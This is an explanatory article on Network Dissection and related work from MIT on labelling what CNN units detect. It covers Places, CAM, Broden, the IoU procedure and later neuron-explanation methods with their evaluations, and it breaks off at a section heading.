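# Aude Oliva and Network Dissection: automatic labelling of what neurons detect

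## Aude Oliva's early work on what scene-recognition networks learn

Aude Oliva is a cognitive and computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2017, she and four co-authors published Network Dissection, a method for automatically naming the visual concept, such as "lamp" or "striped", that a single component of an image-recognition network responds to. Before that, Oliva and her colleagues got such names by showing pictures to people.

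Oliva came to computer vision from psychology. According to her TEDxMIT speaker biography, *Aude Oliva*, she has a bachelor's degree in psychology, master's degrees in experimental psychology and cognitive science, and a doctorate from the Institut National Polytechnique in Grenoble, France. She joined MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences in 2004 and its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) in 2012. She is now a senior research scientist there and co-directs the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab.

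Much of Oliva's research concerns how people grasp a scene. With Antonio Torralba, a computer vision researcher at MIT, she proposed the "spatial envelope", a way to recognise a scene from its overall layout without first identifying its objects. Torralba's doctoral student Bolei Zhou worked closely with Oliva and was first author of the group's four papers discussed below. Zhou's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Representation Learning for Visual Intelligence* (2018), lists the spatial envelope paper among the first vision papers Zhou read, and credits Oliva's knowledge of human vision with giving Zhou a new perspective on the problems in the thesis.

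### Units and activation maps

A convolutional neural network (CNN) converts a photograph's pixel values, layer by layer, into a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "bedroom". In a convolutional layer, the network slides small learned filters, which are grids of numbers, across the layer's input. At each position, it multiplies the filter's numbers by the input values underneath and adds up the products. The total is large wherever the input matches the filter's pattern.

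Each layer has many filters, and each filter's channel is called a unit, or neuron. The unit's responses at all positions form its activation map, a coarse grid over the picture. In AlexNet, a 2012 design that Oliva's group used for much of this work, the last convolutional layer has 256 units, each with a 13-by-13 map. If one of these units responds to lamps, its map for the bedroom photograph has high values in the few cells over the lamp and values near zero elsewhere.

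Training adjusts the filters until the final scores match as closely as possible the labels that people gave the training photographs. No engineer chooses which unit will detect lamps. What each unit responds to is a by-product of training, and researchers have to investigate separately to find out what it is.

### The Places database

In the early 2010s, many image-recognition networks learned from ImageNet, a database of photographs that people had labelled with the objects in them. Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2014) observed that scene recognition had been less successful than object recognition, and suspected that what networks learned from ImageNet did not work well enough for scenes. To address this, they built Places, a database of more than seven million labelled photographs of scenes.

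*Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team built the Places database. They began with about 900 kinds of place from SUN, an earlier MIT database whose makers had searched a dictionary for words that could complete a phrase like "I am in a place". They combined each name with 696 common adjectives ("messy", "sunny") in image searches, which turned up about 60 million pictures. Crowd workers then accepted or rejected the pictures one at a time. The team mixed 60 pictures with known answers into each batch of 750 and threw out any batch whose worker got fewer than 90% of them right. A second pass over the accepted pictures still removed 25.4% of them.

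The adjectives were meant to make the pictures varied, and they seem to have worked. When workers were asked to pick the most similar pair from a mixture of pairs, they chose one from SUN half the time, one from ImageNet 33% of the time and one from Places 17% of the time. The subset that matters most here, Places205, has 2,448,873 training photographs in 205 categories. The full database later grew to 10,624,928 photographs in 434 categories.

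*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) explains why scene labels also turned out to be useful for studying networks. When a network learns to recognise faces, nobody knows in advance what its units should respond to, because the most useful parts may not be eyes, mouths or anything else that has a name. The parts of a bedroom, such as the bed, lamp and walls, all have names, but the network is given only the label "bedroom". If a network trained only on scene labels has a unit that detects lamps, it has learned to do so without being given lamp labels, and a person can recognise this by looking at the images that activate the unit most strongly.

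A network could in principle have sorted scenes by texture, or by the kind of global layout that Oliva and Torralba had used, without learning to detect objects.

### Finding object detectors by hand

The 2014 study, which the team presented at the ICLR conference in 2015, compared two networks with the same AlexNet design. One had learned 1,000 object categories from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and the other had learned 205 scene categories from 2.4 million Places photographs. The scene network chose the right scene for 50.0% of test photographs. A simple classifier using the object network's features was right for 40.8% of the same photographs, so the two networks had evidently learned different things.

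To find out what a network needs to recognise a scene, Zhou and colleagues first removed information from photographs. Researchers had long studied human recognition and cells in the visual cortex this way, simplifying a picture step by step and noting what had to stay. The team divided a correctly classified photograph into segments and removed the one whose loss least reduced the network's score for the correct scene. They repeated this until the network got the scene wrong. The last version it classified correctly contained roughly the minimum it needed.

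They then ran the same procedure on SUN photographs in which people had already outlined and named every object, so that they could count which objects remained. The bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, but a wall remained in only 28% and a window in 21%. A bookcase remained in 96% of bookstores, a painting in 81% of art galleries and a carousel in 75% of amusement parks. The scene network clearly depended on objects. However, the test examines only the network's output, and a bed could affect the final score without any single unit responding to beds.

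Zhou and colleagues therefore measured which part of a picture actually drives a given unit. Vision scientists call this region the receptive field. The network's wiring sets only an upper limit on its size, so they measured it experimentally. They ran about 200,000 pictures through the network and kept those that activated the unit most strongly. They made about 5,000 copies of each, covered a different spot in each copy with a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. A large change meant that the patch had covered something important to the unit. Finally, they lined up the maps of these changes on the point of strongest activation and averaged them.

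In the scene network's last convolutional stage, the wiring lets a unit respond to a region up to 195 pixels across, but the measured regions averaged 72 pixels. In the first layer, the maximum was 19 pixels and the measured average was 17.8. The late units therefore responded to much smaller regions than the design allowed, about the right size to cover an object within a scene. The team also used the measurement to cut out the part of each picture that had activated the unit.

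Crowd workers then labelled the units using those cut-outs. For each unit, a worker looked at the 60 that activated it most strongly and described what they had in common in a word or phrase of their own. The worker then marked the ones that did not fit and placed the concept in one of six groups, from simple elements and colours through textures, surfaces and object parts to whole objects and scenes. Three pictures that activated the unit very weakly were mixed in to check that the worker was paying attention. The unit's precision was the share of pictures that fitted the worker's phrase. In the scene network, one unit was labelled "lamps" with a precision of 84%, another "legs" with 96%, and a third "pool table" with 70%.

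Only about 60% of the units in each layer passed the team's threshold of 75%, so many had no clean description. Among those that passed, early units in both networks responded mostly to colours and simple elements, and late units more often to objects and scenes. Zhou and colleagues counted 115 of the 256 late units in the scene network as not detecting objects, which leaves 141 that did. Zhou's later slides, *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, put the count at 151, against 59 of 256 for the object network. On either figure, the scene network had more than twice as many object detectors as the object network, even though only the object network had been trained with object labels. The object network had more units for parts of objects, which makes sense if it has to tell one dog from another.

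The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how often that object is the most informative one for identifying a scene (0.84) than with how often it occurs in SUN photographs (0.54). This is good evidence that the detectors came from the task, but weaker evidence about what any one unit does. Workers saw only the strongest 60 responses, so a "lamp" unit might also respond more mildly to many other things.

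The method also took a lot of human work. The network has 1,376 units in its five convolutional layers, so one worker would have to judge 82,560 cut-outs to cover them all. The team then had to match the workers' free-form phrases to SUN's object names by hand, and would have to repeat the whole process for each newly trained network. Networks were also getting deeper, from AlexNet's 5 convolutional layers in 2012 to more than 100 in ResNet in 2016, according to Zhou's slides in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*. Zhou called manual annotation "not scalable", and Network Dissection replaced the workers with pictures in which people had marked the concepts once, in advance.

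### Class Activation Mapping

A unit's name describes its behaviour over many pictures but does not explain why the network gave a particular photograph its label. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) addressed that problem in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* with a technique called Class Activation Mapping (CAM), which they presented at the CVPR conference in 2016.

AlexNet ends with fully connected layers, which mix values from every position in the picture, and information about place gets lost in the mixing. The team removed those layers. In their version the network averages each unit's final activation map into a single number, a step called global average pooling, and then computes each class's score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Write $A_k(p)$ for the activation of unit $k$ at cell $p$ of the grid, and $w_{c,k}$ for the weight that class $c$ gives to unit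 $k$. Leaving aside the constant that turns a sum into an average, the score is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_{c,k} \sum_p A_k(p) = \sum_p \sum_k w_{c,k}\, A_k(p).$$

The second form only changes the order of addition, but its inner sum now has a value for each cell. That inner sum is the class activation map:

$$M_c(p) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, A_k(p).$$

The values in the map's cells add up to the class score, so each value is the part of the score that came from that place in the photograph. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph and colouring it produces a heat map.

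A made-up network with two units and maps of four cells shows the arithmetic. One unit responds to beds and the other to lamps. The class "bedroom" has weight 2 for the bed unit and 1 for the lamp unit; "living room" has weights −1 and 2.

| Cell | Bed unit | Lamp unit | "Bedroom" map | "Living room" map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper right | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Lower left | 4 | 0 | 8 | −4 |
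| Lower right | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Sum | 6 | 4 | 16 | 2 |

"Bedroom" has the higher score, 16 to 2. Its map peaks at the lower left, over the bed. The map for "living room" peaks over the lamp and is negative over the bed. Real maps also differ between classes. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part, and the map for "palace" covered the flat part below.

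Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the maps could locate objects, although their networks had learned only from category labels, not from boxes drawn around objects. The team kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. On the test set of the 2014 ImageNet competition, with five guesses per picture, their best network had a localisation error of 37.1%, compared with 34.2% for an AlexNet trained with hand-drawn boxes.

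That is close, but the comparison favours CAM. The 37.1% came from a newer design, GoogLeNet, which had an error of 26.7% when fully supervised. The 37.1% also depended on a rule for proposing several boxes per picture, which the team adopted because it helped on their validation pictures. Without the rule, the error was 42.9%. Later work had a similar weakness. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) found that researchers trying to improve on CAM had been using box annotations to choose their settings. Under a protocol that controlled for this, the five most recent methods had made no major improvement over CAM.

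CAM needs a network that ends in global average pooling, and rebuilding a network that way usually lowered its accuracy by a point or two. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) replaced the class weights with gradients, which measure how much the class score would change if a unit's activations changed. Grad-CAM could therefore draw maps for many kinds of CNN without altering or retraining them.

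Researchers still have no agreed way to judge these heat maps. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on such methods and found that the papers often used different protocols to measure faithfulness, robustness and human trust. To compute one widely used score, researchers multiply the photograph by the map, so that only the highlighted parts stay bright, and measure how far the network's confidence falls. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, tested this score on a meaningless map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels, and it scored about as well as real maps.

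Comparisons between networks also give reason to doubt Grad-CAM maps. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), a study of wafer defects, compared the maps from two equally accurate CNNs and found that they rarely pointed to the same quarter of the image. The two networks may rely on different evidence, but neither set of maps followed the defects.

Even a faithful heat map shows only where the evidence is, so the viewer has to guess what it is. In the table, the "bedroom" map has a 3 at the upper right, but nothing in the map connects that number with a lamp. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this problem in *TextCAM* with two classifiers that shared one image network, one judging shape (cube or ball) and the other colour (red or blue). For a picture of a red ball, the two classifiers' Grad-CAM maps were nearly identical, both centred on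 the ball.

In their 2016 paper, Zhou and colleagues used the weight each class has for every unit to rank the units that counted most towards that class. The leading units for "living room" detected sofas, tables and fireplaces, and those for "classroom" detected blackboards, chairs and tables. They still had to label each unit by looking at the pictures that activated it most strongly.

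## How Network Dissection labels a unit, and what it found

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labels each unit automatically by treating its activation map as a rough outline of something in the picture and comparing it with outlines that people had already drawn. The concept whose outlines best match the unit's becomes its label.

Zhou and David Bau, another doctoral student at MIT, were joint first authors of this conference paper, and Khosla, Oliva and Torralba were co-authors. All but Khosla also wrote an extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), which adds several experiments and a longer list of limits.

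### Broden, the labelled pictures

The team merged five existing image collections in which people had marked concepts. ADE supplied scenes, objects and parts of objects. Pascal-Context added more objects, and Pascal-Part added more parts. OpenSurfaces supplied materials such as metal, and the Describable Textures Dataset supplied textures such as "swirly". A program then gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names. The resulting dataset, which the team called Broden for "broadly and densely labelled", has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, according to Zhou's *Network Dissection* conference slides.

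The team merged synonyms and dropped words for position so that labels would match across the five collections. A black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" counts in Broden as "cat", "leg" and "black". Most labels cover an outlined region of the picture, but texture and scene labels cover the whole picture. An object appears in 491 images on average, compared with 38 for a scene.

### The procedure

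For a unit $k$ in a trained network, the steps are:

1. Run every Broden picture $x$ through the network, without changing its weights, and record the unit's activation map.
2. Pool the unit's activations from every position in every picture, and find the value $T_k$ that only 0.5% of them exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled picture, filling in values smoothly between the cells.
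4. Keep the pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. They form the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$.
5. Compare these masks with the masks $L_c(x)$ that mark each concept $c$, and compute the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the area they cover together.
6. Take the concept with the highest IoU. If the IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.
7. Count the different concepts that have at least one detector in the layer. This number of "unique detectors" is the layer's interpretability score.

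The IoU adds up areas over the whole collection before dividing:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The vertical bars denote the number of pixels. The sums include only pictures with at least one label of the same category as $c$. For example, a picture in which nobody labelled materials can't be used to tell whether a unit detects wood.

Counting unique detectors gives a much lower number than counting every unit that detects an object. In an AlexNet trained on Places365, a subset of Places with 365 scene categories, Zhou reported that 81 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer detected objects, but only 40 different objects. Two of those units detected mountains, with IoUs of 0.13 and 0.11, and counted as one unique detector.

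### What the two thresholds favour

Suppose the pictures have a million pixels in total. The unit's mask then covers 5,000 of them, or 0.5%. Suppose also that 8,000 pixels are labelled "lamp" and that 1,000 of these fall inside the mask. Together, the mask and the label cover 5,000 + 8,000 − 1,000 = 12,000 pixels. The IoU is 1,000/12,000, or about 0.083, which is above the threshold, so the unit counts as a lamp detector.

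Now suppose that "sky" covers 200,000 pixels and that all 5,000 pixels of the unit's mask lie inside it. The IoU is only 5,000/200,000, or 0.025, so the unit fails even though its mask contains nothing but sky. With a mask of this size, no unit could qualify as a detector for a concept that covers more than 125,000 pixels, however precise the mask was. The activation threshold therefore favours concepts that take up a small part of the pictures.

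The IoU threshold, by contrast, is lenient. The lamp unit passes although 4,000 of its 5,000 pixels lie outside any lamp, and it would still pass with just over 500 pixels on lamps. Some spillover is unavoidable because a map of 13 by 13 cells is too coarse to trace a lamp exactly. A mask placed at random would share only about 40 pixels with lamps, far fewer than the 500 or so needed to pass. The label "lamp" therefore means that the unit's strongest responses fall on lamps much more often than chance would predict, but it doesn't show what else the unit responds to.

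In the extended version, Zhou and colleagues tested activation thresholds from 0.25% to 4%. Thresholds tighter than 0.5% identified fewer objects. Looser ones gave more units general labels, such as colours and textures. One unit responded most strongly to paintings and another to horses, but at loose thresholds the best match for both was "brown". The team chose 0.5% to bring out specific concepts, so a unit's label depends partly on that choice. Changing the IoU threshold altered the number of detectors in every network but did not change the networks' ranking.

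### Checking the labels against people

To test whether the labels made sense to people, Bau and colleagues compared them with the human descriptions from the earlier study of an AlexNet trained on Places205. Crowd workers looked at 15 pictures with the patches that most strongly activated a unit, and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. The workers saw human and automatic labels in random order, without knowing which was which, according to the extended version of the paper.

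| Convolutional layer | Units with a valid human description | Human labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels did best at conv5, the last convolutional layer, but human descriptions did better at every layer. The percentages exclude units with no valid human description, including 62 at conv5. At conv1, Broden's colours and textures were enough to label only a minority of the units that people could describe.

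The extended version reports the results by type of concept. At conv5, workers accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object units, against 90% of the human ones. The gap was much wider for texture units, at 39% against 96%. For the 21 scene units, the automatic labels did slightly better, at 86% against 81%. Some mismatches were differences of description rather than plain errors. For example, the method labelled one conv4 unit "crosswalk", where people had written "horizontal lines". As in the earlier study, the workers saw only each unit's strongest responses.

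### The rotation experiment

Labelling single units makes sense only if single units are special in some way. At each position in the picture, conv5 produces 256 numbers, one per unit. These are the coordinates of a point in a space with 256 axes. Any other direction in that space is a weighted mixture of units, and one can test it against Broden in the same way. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that random mixtures of units were just as interpretable as the units themselves.

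Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses. The first, from Szegedy's group, is that interpretable concepts lie in most directions, so a unit's label is no more meaningful than a label for any mixture of units. Replacing the units with mixtures would then change which concepts appeared but not how many. The second is that training aligns concepts with individual units, so mixtures should match fewer concepts.

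They tested this by rotating the axes at random. If $f(x)$ is the 256 numbers and $Q$ is the rotation, the rotated layer is $r = Qf(x)$. Each of its 256 values is a weighted sum of all the original ones. The rotation loses no information, because the reverse rotation $Q^T$ recovers the original numbers. If $g$ is the rest of the network, a network that computes $g(Q^T r)$ gives the same answer as the original for every picture.

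The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations also reduced the number, and larger rotations reduced it more. In the extended version, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and on ImageNet. The number of unique detectors fell in both networks, and it fell more in the Places network, which started with more.

They also checked whether a network could learn from rotated values. They froze the Places365 network up to pool5, the step that shrinks the maps after conv5, and retrained the layers above it from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, compared with 50.3% before retraining.

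These results show that single units match Broden's concepts much more often than random mixtures of units do. A layer can also lose most of its unique detectors while the network stays just as accurate, so accuracy cannot be used to measure interpretability.

Units are not necessarily the best directions to label. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) searched, without using concept labels, for a rotation in which only a few directions respond at each position. The directions they found scored higher than the original units on measures adapted from Network Dissection. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applied the same 0.04 threshold to 512 learned directions in a ResNet18, and 407 passed, covering 269 concepts.

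As for why units line up with concepts, Bau told MIT News, in *Peering into neural networks*, that networks seemed to be trying to approximate a "grandmother neuron." Neuroscientists use that name for a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person or thing.

Later experiments suggest a more mechanical cause, the ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero. Most CNNs apply it to each unit separately, which treats the unit axes differently from all other directions. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the rotation test on ResNet-50, a CNN with 50 layers, and interpretability fell as before. They then trained a version without the ReLU at the output of each block of layers. This version had far fewer detectors even before rotation, and rotation no longer reduced their number.

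Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, designed activation functions that favour directions other than the unit axes. In small networks trained to reconstruct images, the activations clustered around the favoured directions rather than the unit axes. This is good evidence that the choice of function makes certain axes special, but it does not explain why the features along those axes so often match concepts that have English names.

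The effect of a rotation on accuracy also depends on whether it comes before or after the ReLU. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), Brown, Vyas and Bansal rotated a layer's values before the ReLU, froze the layer and retrained the later ones. Accuracy fell significantly. Oliva's group rotated the values after the ReLU, where later layers can undo the rotation.

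### Comparing networks

The team could compare many networks because the labelling was automatic. Most comparisons used the last convolutional layer, where object detectors were again most common.

Among the architectures Bau and colleagues compared, ResNet had the largest number of unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The extended version added DenseNet, which came second. The researchers took this as a sign that deeper networks are more interpretable, but these networks differ in width as well as depth. ResNet-152 has 2,048 units in its last convolutional layer, eight times as many as AlexNet. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first.

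The team also tested width more directly by increasing AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units. The wider network had many more unique detectors, although its accuracy was about half a percentage point lower. Going up to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few further concepts. Width was not the only difference, since the wide network also replaced AlexNet's fully connected layers with global average pooling, as in Class Activation Mapping.

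Tests with people have not confirmed that newer networks are easier to interpret. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people pictures that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. Across nine models, including a ResNet and a DenseNet, none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. This does not contradict the 2017 ranking outright. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over randomly chosen units, whereas Network Dissection counts the different concepts detected in a layer, so a network can rank higher without its typical unit being any clearer.

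Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in that test too. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, they replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, a newer design that processes a picture as a set of patches. Small differences between models on the original test are therefore unreliable.

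**Training data.** Among networks with the same architecture, those trained on Places had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet, which matches the earlier hand labelling. In the extended version, a ResNet18 trained from scratch to write captions also developed many object detectors, which suggests that training on sentences can produce them just as training on category labels does.

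**Self-supervision.** A self-supervised network learns from a task that needs no human labels, such as reassembling a scrambled picture. In the conference paper, Bau and colleagues tested ten such networks, all based on AlexNet. The networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and the project page says that none came close to the networks trained on ImageNet or Places labels. Their detectors also reflected the training task. A network that learned to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, because it never received colour as input. One that learned to predict a video's sound had units for cars and heads, which are useful for guessing sounds.

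Colin and colleagues found a similar gap in much newer models with a different method. They asked people to point to where a feature would respond in a new picture. A vision transformer trained on category labels scored 86, where 50 is chance, and two self-supervised models of similar size scored 71 and 79.6. Two models trained on pictures paired with text also scored below the label-trained model, at 79.7 and 71.4, so training with text does not reliably close the gap.

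Three AlexNets trained from different random weights had similar numbers of detectors. Removing dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values to speed up training, reduced interpretability significantly, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspected that the rescaling makes it easy for a network to rotate its axes during training, but they did not test this. That explanation must be incomplete, because ResNet and DenseNet both use batch normalisation and ranked highest for interpretability.

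Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps. The extended version followed individual units and found that some changed their concept: two units first detected roads and later detected cars and aeroplanes. Zhou and colleagues also took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on Places365. Of its 256 conv5 units, 139 kept their concept. One that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector. Most of the 117 units that changed switched to a concept that looked similar, and only 8 showed no clear resemblance between the old concept and the new one.

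To test the networks on a new task, the team fed their last-layer activations to a simple classifier for 40 kinds of human action. Networks with more unique object detectors tended to give better results. However, the supervised and self-supervised networks formed two clusters, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between them. The best network for the task was a ResNet trained on ImageNet, which had fewer object detectors than the same design trained on Places.

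The extended version also used the labels to explain individual predictions, adding information that heat maps lack. For a single photograph, Zhou and colleagues multiplied each unit's total activation by its weight for the predicted class, then listed the units with the largest products. For a photograph classified as "gardening", these were units for person, arm, plate and potted plant. The classifier labelled another gardening photograph "cutting vegetables". Its list included a table unit that had responded to the ground, which may explain the error.

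### Limits the authors conceded

In the conference paper, Bau and colleagues acknowledged that the method is only as good as its labelled pictures. A unit may respond to something anyone would recognise, but if Broden lacks the concept, the unit scores poorly. The extended version gives "the corner of a room" as an example. A unit can also be too specific for Broden. One that detects only the legs of wooden stools would cover so little of each chair that its IoU with "chair" would be low.

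Zhou and colleagues added that the method tests units one at a time, so it misses concepts that a group of units represents jointly. The enlarged maps may also be a few pixels out of place, which lowers the IoU. All of these problems make the method overlook units or concepts, so a unit without a label is not necessarily meaningless. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledged that counting unique detectors may favour large networks, which matters for their ranking of architectures.

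A unit may also pass the threshold for several concepts, but the method keeps only the best match, so a unit that responds to both lamps and umbrellas might be labelled only "lamp". Colin and colleagues, who credit Network Dissection as the first framework for comparing interpretability across models, object that it equates matching a listed concept with being understandable to people. In their experiments, the two did not always coincide.

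## How to check a unit's label, and the methods that followed

A label from Network Dissection can mislead for several reasons. Broden may lack the right word, or the label may fit only the unit's strongest responses. The network may make little use of the unit, or a single unit may be the wrong thing to label. Researchers have since developed a check for each of these problems. Bau, Zhou and Torralba took part in several of the main studies, but Oliva co-wrote none of them.

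### Richer vocabularies

Network Dissection gives each unit one concept from a fixed list. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept its masks and IoU score but allowed labels that join several concepts with AND, OR and NOT.

The earlier lamp unit's mask covered 5,000 pixels, 1,000 of them on lamps. If umbrellas cover another 8,000 pixels, as many as lamps do, with a different 1,000 inside the mask, either word alone has an IoU of about 0.083. "Lamp OR umbrella" has an IoU of 2,000/19,000, or about 0.105, so the combined label is the better match.

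There are too many possible formulas to try them all. Mu and Andreas started with single concepts and kept the ten best matches. They added one concept to each, kept the ten best results, and repeated this until the formulas had ten concepts. This search can miss the best formula, as *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out.

They applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The unit's ten-concept formula had an IoU of 0.17 and included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields. The unit evidently responded to most kinds of sports field.

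Allowing longer formulas could not have lowered the average IoU, because the search can always keep a shorter one. Mu and Andreas learned more by inspecting 128 randomly chosen units and their formulas. They judged that 69% of the units had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things. One meaningful unit had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, which Broden does not label, so a person had to work out what the formula meant.

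Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the fixed list with free text. Their method, MILAN, builds directly on Network Dissection: it represents a unit by the 15 pictures that activate it most, with the active regions highlighted. Bau and Torralba were among the authors. The team first collected descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven networks, three for each unit, and used them to train two models. One estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would give description $d$ for the set of highlighted pictures $E$. The other estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would give that description for any unit at all. MILAN generates 50 likely descriptions and chooses the one with the highest value of

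$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \log p(d).$$

The second term penalises descriptions that would suit almost any unit, which favours specific ones like "splashes of water" over vague ones.

To test MILAN on networks it had not been trained on, Hernandez and colleagues measured how closely its descriptions matched the meaning of human-written ones. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on four networks, Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25, and the logical formulas between 0.01 and 0.03. The comparison favours MILAN, which learned from human descriptions, and penalises formulas for not reading like sentences. It measures whether a label resembles what a person would write, not whether it predicts the unit's behaviour. MILAN also wrongly described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and it missed the cupcakes in a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes.

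*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) returned to logical formulas but used a vision model, instead of people, to outline the concepts. Users can therefore add concepts that nobody has marked by hand, but the labels depend on how well the vision model recognises those concepts.

### Testing labels beyond the strongest responses

Apart from some later variants, these methods all label a unit from a small fraction of its activity. Network Dissection uses the top 0.5% of activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) argued that such labels are incomplete. They divided each unit's activations into several ranges, from weak to strong, and searched for a separate formula for each range.

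Another approach is to hide the activations and try to predict them from the label. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did this at OpenAI for GPT-2 XL, a language model. Such models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each neuron has an activation for every token. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give GPT-4, a much larger model, passages that strongly activate the neuron, along with the activation for each token. GPT-4 writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
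2. Give GPT-4 only the explanation and some test passages. It predicts the neuron's activation for each token.
3. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means that the explanation was no help.

OpenAI's method has a similar aim to Network Dissection, but there is less evidence that Network Dissection directly influenced it than there is for MILAN. OpenAI presented the method as a replacement for manual inspection, and its announcement does not mention Network Dissection.

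OpenAI produced explanations for all 307,200 neurons and reported that the vast majority scored poorly, though more than 1,000 reached 0.8. The average in one layer was only 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht (2024) in *Automated Interpretability*, and scores fell sharply for neurons from larger models. A low score does not necessarily mean that GPT-4 missed a simple explanation, since a polysemantic neuron may not have one.

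High scores can also be misleading. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) explained in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that OpenAI computed each score from ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake will show up only if one of the random passages contains "2001", which is unlikely, so the wrong explanation can get a perfect score.

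Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the neurons that had scored at least 0.8, using sentences written to expose such mistakes. The neurons responded to only 64% of the sentences containing something that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered only half of the things that activated the neurons. Within this group, explanations with higher OpenAI scores were no more accurate than the rest.

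Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) examined the scoring methods themselves in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Their example is a unit that responds to pets. Out of six pictures, it responds to two dogs and a cat, but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. One can score a label by the share of the three pictures the unit responds to that fit the label, or by the label's IoU over all six.

| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit | IoU |
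|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 |

The first score cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", because it does not count the animals that leave the unit inactive. Oikarinen and colleagues tested for such failures more generally by altering the labels that recorded which inputs contained a concept. They either removed half of a concept's labels at random, making it too narrow, or doubled their number by adding labels to random inputs, making it too broad. A useful score should fall in both cases.

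Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests. IoU was one of them, which supports Bau and colleagues' choice of it in 2017. Correlation passed when the researchers used a random sample of inputs but failed when half the sample came from the strongest responses, as in OpenAI's scoring. The usual human check, based only on a unit's strongest responses, never detected the extra labels, so the crowd workers' approval of Network Dissection's labels is weak evidence that those labels were specific enough.

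Passing these tests is a minimum requirement. IoU still treats every activation as either on or off, and it identified the correct label less reliably than correlation did on units whose label was known.

### Switching units off

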